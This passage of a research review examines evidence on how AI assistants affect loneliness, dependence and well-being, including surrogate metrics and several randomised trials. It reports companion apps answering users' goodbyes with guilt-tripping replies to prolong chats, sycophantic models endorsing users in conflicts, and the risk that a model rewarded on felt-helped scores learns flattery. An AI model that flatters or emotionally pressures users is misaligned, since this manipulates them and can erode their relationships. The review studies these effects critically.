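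Removing the shared error isn't always worthwhile if the aim is only to choose the best surrogate. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate measures at the online retailer Zalando. Measures with more shared error also tended to have true effects that were more closely correlated with those on the long-run outcome (rank correlation 0.65). In simulations based on these data, ranking two candidates without correction gave the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% with the strongest correction.

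Provenzano explains this with two candidates. Their true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8, and their shared errors are 1.0 and 0.4. Without a correction, the company compares the sums, 2.0 and 1.2, which differ by 0.8. With a perfect correction, it compares 1.0 and 0.8, which differ by 0.2, and it needs about 16 times as many experiments to see this smaller gap equally clearly.

The result assumes that if two measures are correlated across people, the effects of product changes on those measures are correlated in the same direction. Provenzano notes that other researchers expect the opposite on some platforms, where people who click more generally buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Flattery by an assistant could create a similar problem. People who feel helped may generally be doing well, but a change that makes the assistant more flattering could make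 people feel more helped without improving their lives. In that case, leaving the shared error in would favour the wrong surrogate.

### What past experiments can't teach

Even a correct slope reflects the kinds of change a company has tried before. If past changes that made people feel more helped also tended to displace friendships, the slope will include the typical harm from that displacement. It will predict well for similar changes, but for a change that makes answers more accurate, it will predict a worse outcome than the change would produce. Bibaut and colleagues show that the slope isolates the effect that runs through the surrogate only if the changes' other effects on the outcome are unrelated to their effects on the surrogate.

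Sigerson and colleagues therefore advise against using an index learned from, say, experiments with notifications to judge a new ranking algorithm. They also describe how a company can make a good surrogate unreliable by trying to raise it. If use on day 7 has predicted use on day 60 in past experiments, a team that starts sending notifications every seven days will raise use on day 7, but it has no reason to expect the same improvement on day 60. A felt-helped score is just as vulnerable, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to get them through flattery, and the scores may then stop predicting well-being.

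Past experiments are also scarce. To estimate a separate weight for each surrogate, a company needs at least as many long experiments as surrogates, and in practice many more.

### The short-run version of the same measure

The simplest surrogate for a long-run outcome is the same measure taken earlier, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate* and report that more elaborate indices often fail to beat it. The outcome's early values reflect any path that has already begun to affect it, even if nobody measured that path separately. The conversion factor is the only weight that can be wrong. Managers can also understand an autosurrogate, whereas the workshop participants said that people lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it changed.

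The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is an easier test than predicting the size of an effect. In the job-training trial, the early effect on employment had the right sign but was almost twice the long-run effect.

For well-being, the obvious autosurrogate is a well-being survey at the end of the test. In the invented example, it might have picked up some of the harm from neglected friendships. A company that measures only hours and felt-helped scores leaves out the measure most likely to reveal such harm. But an early survey will miss harm that hasn't started. Someone who cancels two dinners in the first fortnight may feel fine until friends stop inviting them months later, which is a reason to ask about social contact as well.

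Sigerson and colleagues list cases where autosurrogates do badly, including rare events (such as booking a holiday) and radically new products. Mental-health crises are also rare, so few users will have one during a two-week test. The first AI companion with a long memory might count as a radically new product.

### Changes that continue after the test

The job-training programme lasted for a limited time, and then people got on with their lives. A new version of an assistant usually stays in place after the test and keeps affecting users. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, explain that an ordinary surrogate index then answers the wrong question. The company wants to know

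E[Y(new version throughout) − Y(old version throughout)]

but the index estimates

E[Y(new version during the test, old version afterwards) − Y(old version throughout)]

The second quantity is only the carry-over from the test period, and it can differ greatly from the first. Suppose each month with a warmer model lowers well-being by 0.2 points, and half of any earlier effect persists into the next month. If the warmer model stays, the effect grows from −0.2 in the first month to −0.3 in the second and approaches −0.4 within a year. If everyone returns to the old model after the first month, almost none of the effect remains by the end of the year. An index that perfectly predicted the carry-over would therefore make the warmer model look harmless.

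Huang and colleagues propose predicting one period at a time. During the experiment, researchers learn how one month's surrogates affect the next month's under each version. They then apply this step repeatedly, assuming each user stays on their assigned version, up to the date they care about. In the example, researchers could estimate both the monthly loss of 0.2 and the 50% carry-over from a few months of data, and repeating the step would give −0.4.

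The team tested this on two long experiments at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users. They used the early part of each experiment to predict the later part. On average, their method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed the current effect would stay the same.

The method still needs surrogacy to hold, now at every step. The surrogates in one period must capture everything about the past that matters for the next, and each step must work the same way as the one before. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach by Tran and colleagues that relies on similar assumptions. These assumptions would be doubtful for an assistant whose memory grows, because a warm reply in month ten may draw on much more personal information than one in month one.

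Hartog and colleagues use 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict what effect a new change will have on day 55. They find the past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days followed a path similar to the new change's, then fit a regression to those experiments alone. This method doesn't assume that the surrogates capture the whole effect. If the changes in the past experiments stayed in place throughout, the later results already include the effect of continued exposure.

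Hartog and colleagues also present evidence that both surrogacy and comparability fail in DoorDash's data. Their own method instead assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population of experiments as the old ones. That is reasonable for a change to a delivery app that resembles many already tested, but less reasonable for a new kind of feature, such as an assistant's first voice mode.

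### What a well-being index for assistants would need

The first requirement is long-run data on well-being itself. A company would have to survey the same users at the start and after a year, and try hard to reach those who had stopped using the assistant. Usage records can't replace these surveys, because an index trained to predict next year's use will rise when a change makes people dependent.

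The surrogates would need to cover the main ways an assistant could help or harm someone. Minutes of use would be a worse surrogate than any of early well-being, time with other people, difficulty cutting down, distress when the assistant is unavailable, or whether the assistant helped with a real task. The company would also need to record how lonely people were before the test, to reduce confounding and to make separate predictions for lonely users.

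It would then have to check the index against long randomised experiments that changed the assistant's behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues consider this check indispensable, and say that even a few such experiments are very valuable. Learning the weights from experiments would require many more participants. By the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 completed surveys per arm. Twenty experiments of that size, with two arms each, would need about 250,000 people to answer a survey a year later, and many of the individual effects would still be barely distinguishable from noise.

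The index would also go out of date, because a felt-helped score of 4 might mean something different for a model that makes fewer mistakes or flatters more skilfully. The company would have to repeat some of the long experiments with newer models, and avoid using the index as a training target in the meantime.

The published work described here has mostly focused on outcomes other than well-being. Bibaut and colleagues name habitual use, subscriber retention and revenue as typical long-run goals, and Provenzano names customer lifetime value. None of these papers presents an index of an assistant's long-run effect on well-being. An AI company could have one for internal use, but outsiders could judge how well it works only if the company published the long experiments behind it.

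## Trials that assign people to different assistant behaviours

Researchers can directly measure an assistant's effect on loneliness and dependence by randomly assigning people to versions that behave differently and questioning them afterwards. Most such experiments last a single session, but a few have lasted three or four weeks.

### What one session can show

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They sent 1,200 farewells to six apps, each after a short chat in which GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

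To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the team had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a ready-made farewell. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. The table shows what people did next, on average.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written |
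|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day (control) | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the control did, and the most effective one increased that time about sixfold. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, seems to refer to the number of messages rather than time.

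It is less clear which feature of the replies kept people chatting. The control reply ends the conversation, while a hint about one more thing invites the user to ask what it is, and almost anyone might ask out of politeness. A control that asked an ordinary question would show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure. The extra time was associated with curiosity, and the extra messages with curiosity or anger, but neither was associated with enjoyment. However, people rated these feelings after the extra chat, which may have influenced their ratings.

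In everyday use, the effect on total time could be small. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish. If each of those farewells added 82 seconds, the average conversation would be about nine seconds longer. The tactics may also drive people away. In another of the team's experiments, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

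Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested flattering advice in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 0.6 points more inclined to use the model again for similar questions.

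The "dependence" in the title is based largely on people saying they were inclined to return and on higher ratings of trust. Neither shows that people felt distress without the assistant or had difficulty cutting down. The experiment had no neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap is therefore between approval and disapproval, and part of it may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

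In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery and friendliness separately. They gave people replies about an imagined dispute that either took their side or did not, in either a warm or a machine-like tone. Replies that took people's side changed how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but tone had no detectable effect on either.

A single-session trial can show that a behaviour has an immediate effect, and it costs little enough that researchers can compare many versions. It can't show whether people who plan to return do so, whether they tire of the behaviour, or whether their friendships change.

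### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues summarise it alongside their study of ChatGPT's logs, and Fang and colleagues report it in full. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured four outcomes, which were loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

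OpenAI says the trial was designed to identify the effects of features such as the model's personality. The comparison between the two voices comes closest to this. Comparing text with voice mainly tests the effect of the medium, and comparing types of conversation mainly tests the effect of what people talk about.

The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The March 2025 abstract stated that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness while tending to lower dependence. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It emphasises that people who chose to use the chatbot more had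 worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, but this is only a correlation.

Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects against loneliness is relying on a claim that no longer appears in the revised abstract.

### Why "controlling for usage" can create an effect

The March version reports some results after controlling for how long people used ChatGPT. This adjustment can make an effect appear where there is none, because usage is a post-treatment variable, meaning the assigned mode may have changed it. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

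Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to use an assistant by text and 1,000 by voice, and half of each group are socially isolated. Isolated people end the trial with a loneliness score of 6 and the others with a score of 4, whichever mode they use, so the mode has no effect on loneliness. With text, 60% of the isolated people and 20% of the others become heavy users. With voice, 90% of the isolated people and 60% of the others do, because voice is more appealing.

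| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who are isolated | 300 of 400 | 450 of 750 |
| Average loneliness of heavy users | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Light users who are isolated | 200 of 600 | 50 of 250 |
| Average loneliness of light users | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Average loneliness of everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Voice seems to reduce loneliness by about 0.3 points among both heavy and light users. Mostly isolated people become heavy users of text, but many people who are not isolated also become heavy users of voice, which lowers the average loneliness of that group. The few people who still use voice lightly are mostly not isolated, so their average is also lower than that of light text users. Random assignment made the full voice and text groups comparable, but comparing only people with similar usage means comparing groups that differ in how isolated they are.

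Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing everyone according to the mode they were assigned and adjusting only for facts recorded before the trial, such as initial loneliness. A claim that voice helps light users but not heavy users is open to the same bias, because the mode may have changed how much people used the assistant.

The conditions may have had effects even though none were statistically significant. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes. If initial and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the initial scores would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.13. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects, particularly on the dependence scales, where most people scored near the minimum.

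### Turning warmth up and down

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a larger trial that focused more closely on the assistant's behaviour. In it, Kirk and colleagues varied what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. The resulting models are the "warm" and "cold" ones described earlier.

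They controlled the warmth with a *steering vector*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer while the model is writing:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. A positive λ makes the model warmer, a negative λ makes it colder, and a λ of zero leaves it unchanged. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta has published.

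To find v, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with a warm version and a cold one. The team then adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. In a separate study, 297 people perceived the replies as steadily warmer as λ increased, and the replies lost little coherence.

Written instructions are a simpler way to make a model warm than steering, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. However, that test used steering doses of ±1.5, which were stronger than the trial's maximum of ±1.

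As the model became warmer, its average score on tests of sycophancy also rose, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial therefore estimates the combined effect of warmth and sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the two can have quite different effects.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. It also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between groups. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the model in one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

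### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may crave something they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, and called this sadness *separation distress*.

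The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
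| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |

The warm models' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 over the month. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the lead disappeared because people found the cold models more engaging over time. A one-session test would therefore overstate the appeal of a warm model and understate that of a cold one.

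Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good. In earlier weeks, people who were sad that the week's conversations were over only had to wait until Monday for more. The trend may therefore partly reflect the end of the study rather than steadily growing attachment. The study's end doesn't explain the six-point difference between warm and cold models, since both groups faced it.

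Both liking and wanting peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Because the team tested only five doses, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28. Making such a model a little warmer would probably increase both its appeal and users' attachment, so a company that tuned its model for maximum engagement would end up near the dose that creates the most attachment.

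### Choosing to say goodbye

People may report sadness they don't feel, so at the end of the study Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned them nothing more. About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately, which suggests that the choice reflects some attachment.

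Politeness or curiosity could also lead someone to say goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but fairly common with the coldest one, so there was no clear overall difference between the warm and cold groups. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models.

The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after one session. But the team didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and those who signed up for a month of daily conversations may have been more interested in AI to begin with. Some of the less interested ones had also left by the end.

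### One extra person in 23

To look for dependence in individuals, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call rising wanting with falling liking a sign of "dependency formation". It was more common with warm models than with cold ones, with one extra case for every 23 people. This figure is the *number needed to harm*:

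number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the warm models − share affected with the cold models)

A number needed to harm of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 25% compared with 21%. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. The two-sided 95% interval for the number needed to harm runs from about 12 to well into the hundreds. For people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimated number needed to harm was 11, with stronger statistical support (p = 0.002).

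The profile is also far from a diagnosis. It depends on the direction of the two trends, so someone who found the model slightly less engaging each week and was a little sadder at the end would fit it. Warm models became less appealing over the month and cold ones more appealing, which could make the profile more common with warm models even if wanting rose equally in both groups. The profile also doesn't measure whether people struggled to control their use, which would have been hard to observe in the trial because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid people to attend.

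The direct comparisons of sadness and future intentions are better evidence about attachment, because they don't depend on sorting people into types.

### Effects on emotional and social health

Kirk and colleagues combined four standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth had no discernible effect on either. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the interval for social health was similarly narrow. These results are good evidence against a large average effect within four weeks. People felt about 2.5 points more positive straight after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but that benefit faded over the month.

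The topic of conversation seemed to matter slightly more. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to politics (−0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether emotional conversations had lowered emotional health or political ones had raised it, the team compared the month-long trial with the single-session study. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher after a month of political conversations than after a single one, but a month of emotional conversations made no clear difference. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

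The political benefit is estimated at 0.09, but its printed confidence interval is 0.08 to 0.25, including in the paper's second version. This looks like a mistake, because an interval from this kind of regression should be centred on its estimate, and the middle of this one is about 0.17. The 0.09 is probably correct, because subtracting it from the 0.01 for emotional conversations gives −0.08, close to the randomised difference of −0.06, whereas subtracting 0.17 would give −0.16.

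Even with a corrected interval, the benefit would be uncertain because it depends on comparing people in two separate studies. People with stable routines may be more likely to sign up for a month of weekday sessions, and may also have a better month. Regular paid work could also improve their mood, whatever they talk about. The randomised comparison shows that talking about politics led to slightly better emotional health than talking about personal topics, but not whether either was better than no conversation.

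### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested flattery over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where automatic agreement could do harm, so the results may overstate the effects of flattery in everyday use.

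This trial includes a neutral version, so it tests the effects of flattery better than a trial that only compares approval with criticism. Models tend to flatter by default, so the team used a second pass to remove any praise or agreement from the neutral replies.

People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic version than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people, and how well they felt others understood them did not clearly change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their relationships more harshly because it was so easy to feel understood by the AI.

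The finding of lower satisfaction is promising but needs replication. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the team had listed it in advance, and three of the four main outcomes showed no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The trial also can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral advice raised it, because the satisfaction question was in the weekly surveys, which the group without AI did not take. The title's claim that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from a separate single-session experiment, in which people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

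### Where the trials agree and differ

| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 981 | 2,028 | 1,364 |
| Length | Four weeks | Four weeks | Three weeks |
| Assigned differences | Text or voice; type of conversation | Warmth; topic; memory | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no AI |
| Attachment and reliance | No significant effect on dependence | More sadness at parting and more desire for AI companionship with warm models | Weaker preference for human advice with flattery |
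| Social and emotional life | No significant effect on loneliness or social interaction | No discernible effect of warmth on emotional or social health | Lower social satisfaction with flattery; no change in time with others |

None of the trials found that the assistant's behaviour clearly changed people's general emotional well-being or how much they socialised. Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. found changes in how people related to the AI, but Fang et al. did not.

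Several things could plausibly explain this difference. A warm model that claims to have feelings differs more from a cold, formal one than an engaging voice does from a neutral voice. Kirk and colleagues also had more people in each comparison, and their 100-point question about sadness can detect mild attachment. The dependence scales in the ChatGPT trial cover more serious problems and, as noted earlier, may have missed any effect from the first week. Attachment could therefore have risen slightly in both trials but been detected in only one.

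The trials also treated usage differently. Participants in the ChatGPT trial could choose to talk for longer, so the researchers could see whether a more engaging voice led to more use. Kirk and colleagues scheduled short sessions, which kept time with the model similar across groups. This makes it easier to attribute differences to warmth itself, but it means the trial couldn't detect any harm that warmth might cause by keeping people talking for longer.

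Participants in both four-week trials spent little time talking to the assistant. Average daily use in the ChatGPT trial adds up to between two and three hours over the four weeks, and the UK trial's twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to between 1.7 and 3.3 hours. Someone deeply involved with an AI companion may talk to it for that long in one day.

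## Trials that assign people to use AI or go without

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, note that participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial, as a whole, became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Researchers can create such a group in two ways. A *starting trial* asks a random half of its participants to take up a chatbot. A *stopping trial* asks a random half of current users to give theirs up. If Y is loneliness at the end of the trial, the two effects are

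starting effect = E[Y(starts) − Y(does not start) | non-users]

stopping effect = E[Y(stops) − Y(carries on) | current users]

A trial that has people start using an assistant measures its effect on new users, while a trial that has people stop measures the effect of interrupting an established habit, so one result can't be assumed to be the reverse of the other. Suppose a man who phones his mother with cooking questions gets an assistant. For the first two weeks he uses both, but a year later he has stopped phoning her. A two-week starting trial would miss the lost calls. If he then gave up the assistant for two weeks, he might phone his mother again at once, or he might have lost the habit and simply miss the assistant.

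Non-users are also becoming harder to find. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Zhao told Dolan (2026) that her team chose to test stopping because AI assistants were already common and many researchers had studied what happens when people start. A trial that asks people to start using AI today may therefore add a new kind of use, such as daily chats with a companion, to their existing AI use.

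### Starting to talk to a chatbot

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that Li, Dunn and colleagues at the university ran with 296 first-term students. Every day for two weeks, one group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15.

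Only texting another student clearly reduced loneliness. 404 Media reports a fall of around 9% in that group and around 2% in each of the other two. But students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' messages to each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner.

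There are simpler explanations too. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group, and that a third of the people who texted a human exchanged contact details. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a potential new friend, not just with messages written by a human.

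Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and used screenshots to check that they did. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

This is weak evidence that Replika has no effect. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, much larger than most effects in this field. On one measure, a five-point scale of "desire to socially connect", the Replika group scored about half a point higher after one and two weeks, though the gap had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater wish to connect with other people. But the scale measures whether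 people want or need company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could also be a mild sign of loneliness.

The paper gives more emphasis to another result: people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it affected their social lives more. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed. The same pattern appeared more weakly among people who played word games (0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika), which may be because some participants give higher ratings to everything.

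### What the comparison group does

The figures from Li and colleagues' trial support three different conclusions about the same chatbot.

| Compared with | What chatting with Sam seems to do |
|---|---|
| The same students two weeks earlier | Reduces loneliness by about 2% |
| Writing a one-sentence journal | Makes no difference |
| Texting a fellow student | Leaves people lonelier, by about 7 percentage points |

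*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of the wellness app Flourish among students. Loneliness fell over the term both in students who had the app and in those who did not, but it fell faster in those who had it. Only that difference is evidence that the app helped, because students may become less lonely anyway as they settle in.

The other two rows are relevant to different practical questions. A university deciding whether to buy a chatbot or pair up its students needs the comparison with a fellow student. The comparison with the journal group shows whether the chatbot adds anything to a short daily routine of writing about one's life. Neither comparison shows how the chatbot would affect someone who would otherwise do nothing in particular, because the trial had no such group.

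The choice of comparison also affects what a trial can show about dependence. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word games. The researchers conclude that Replika was not more habit-forming than the games. But daily puzzles give people a reason to come back every day, so Replika could be less habit-forming than Wordle and still be more habit-forming than reading a magazine. Continued use also doesn't show that people would feel distress without the activity.

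Even trials that compare a chatbot with no assigned activity have had conflicting results. In a one-week trial of about 1,100 people, described in To Vima, those who talked to an AI companion every day reported an average drop in loneliness of 16 points on a 100-point scale. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The conversations increased both loneliness and depressed mood, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone.

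The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the relief in the one-week trial did not build up across sessions. A companion could make people feel less lonely for an hour each evening without improving how connected they generally feel. This could also explain why the same research team found that a companion relieved momentary loneliness more than journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, while Li and colleagues found neither result after two weeks.

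The French trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). Fréget, Reshef and Senik calculated in their preregistered plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), that even 8,000 finishers would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The harm could therefore be real but very small. It may also come partly from the task rather than the AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination, but so might writing about one's problems every day for a month. Adding a group that did this writing without AI would help separate the effect of the task from that of the AI.

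### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran their stopping trial between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 met the entry criteria and 625 took part. The team asked 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to avoid them for one day.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. If someone used a different assistant on their phone, the researchers would know only if the person admitted it. Of the 500 people who finished the two-week phase, about 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group completed their break without a known violation.

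| Outcome | Effect of two weeks off compared with one day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Social support | +0.10 (p = 0.02) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (p = 0.58) |

The effect on loneliness is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. The team found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

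Although the estimated benefit was larger after the break than during it, the true effect could easily have stayed the same or shrunk. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 during the break and −0.30 to −0.03 afterwards.

### How strong is the evidence?

Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than this target suggests, but it still had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05, a study like this would usually miss it, and any statistically significant estimate would exaggerate it. So the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

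The main analysis also departed from the registered plan, which was to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for loneliness at the start. The team instead used all the survey waves together and added demographic characteristics. Both changes are reasonable ways to improve precision, and the team reports that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. But the p-value was 0.03, so a small change in the estimate could make the result non-significant.

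More people dropped out of the one-day group, even though the team had chosen a one-day break partly to prevent unequal drop-out. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. This may be because the bonus for completing the break was $80 for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. If the one-day group had finished at the same rate, it would have had about 37 more people in the final survey. To explain the whole effect, those 37 would need to have become less lonely than the rest of their group by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is unlikely. But a difference of 0.1 could make the result non-significant.

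Participants also knew how long their own break was, and those with a long one may have expected to feel more sociable. After the break, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The records are noisy and cover only some participants, so the reports and the records could both be accurate. But if people exaggerated how much they had cut down, they may also have exaggerated how much their social lives had improved.

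The trial included only people who agreed to stop for pay, so it probably left out some of the most dependent users. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) instead selected 11 frequent users in South Korea, partly for their dependence on language models. They went without the models for four days, wrote at least five diary entries a day and then gave interviews. Such a study can describe an interrupted habit in detail, but it has no comparison group, so it can't measure how going without the models affects loneliness.

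### Why practical use might matter

About 84% of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. It may therefore seem odd that giving it up would make people less lonely, when making an AI companion much warmer had no discernible effect on social health.

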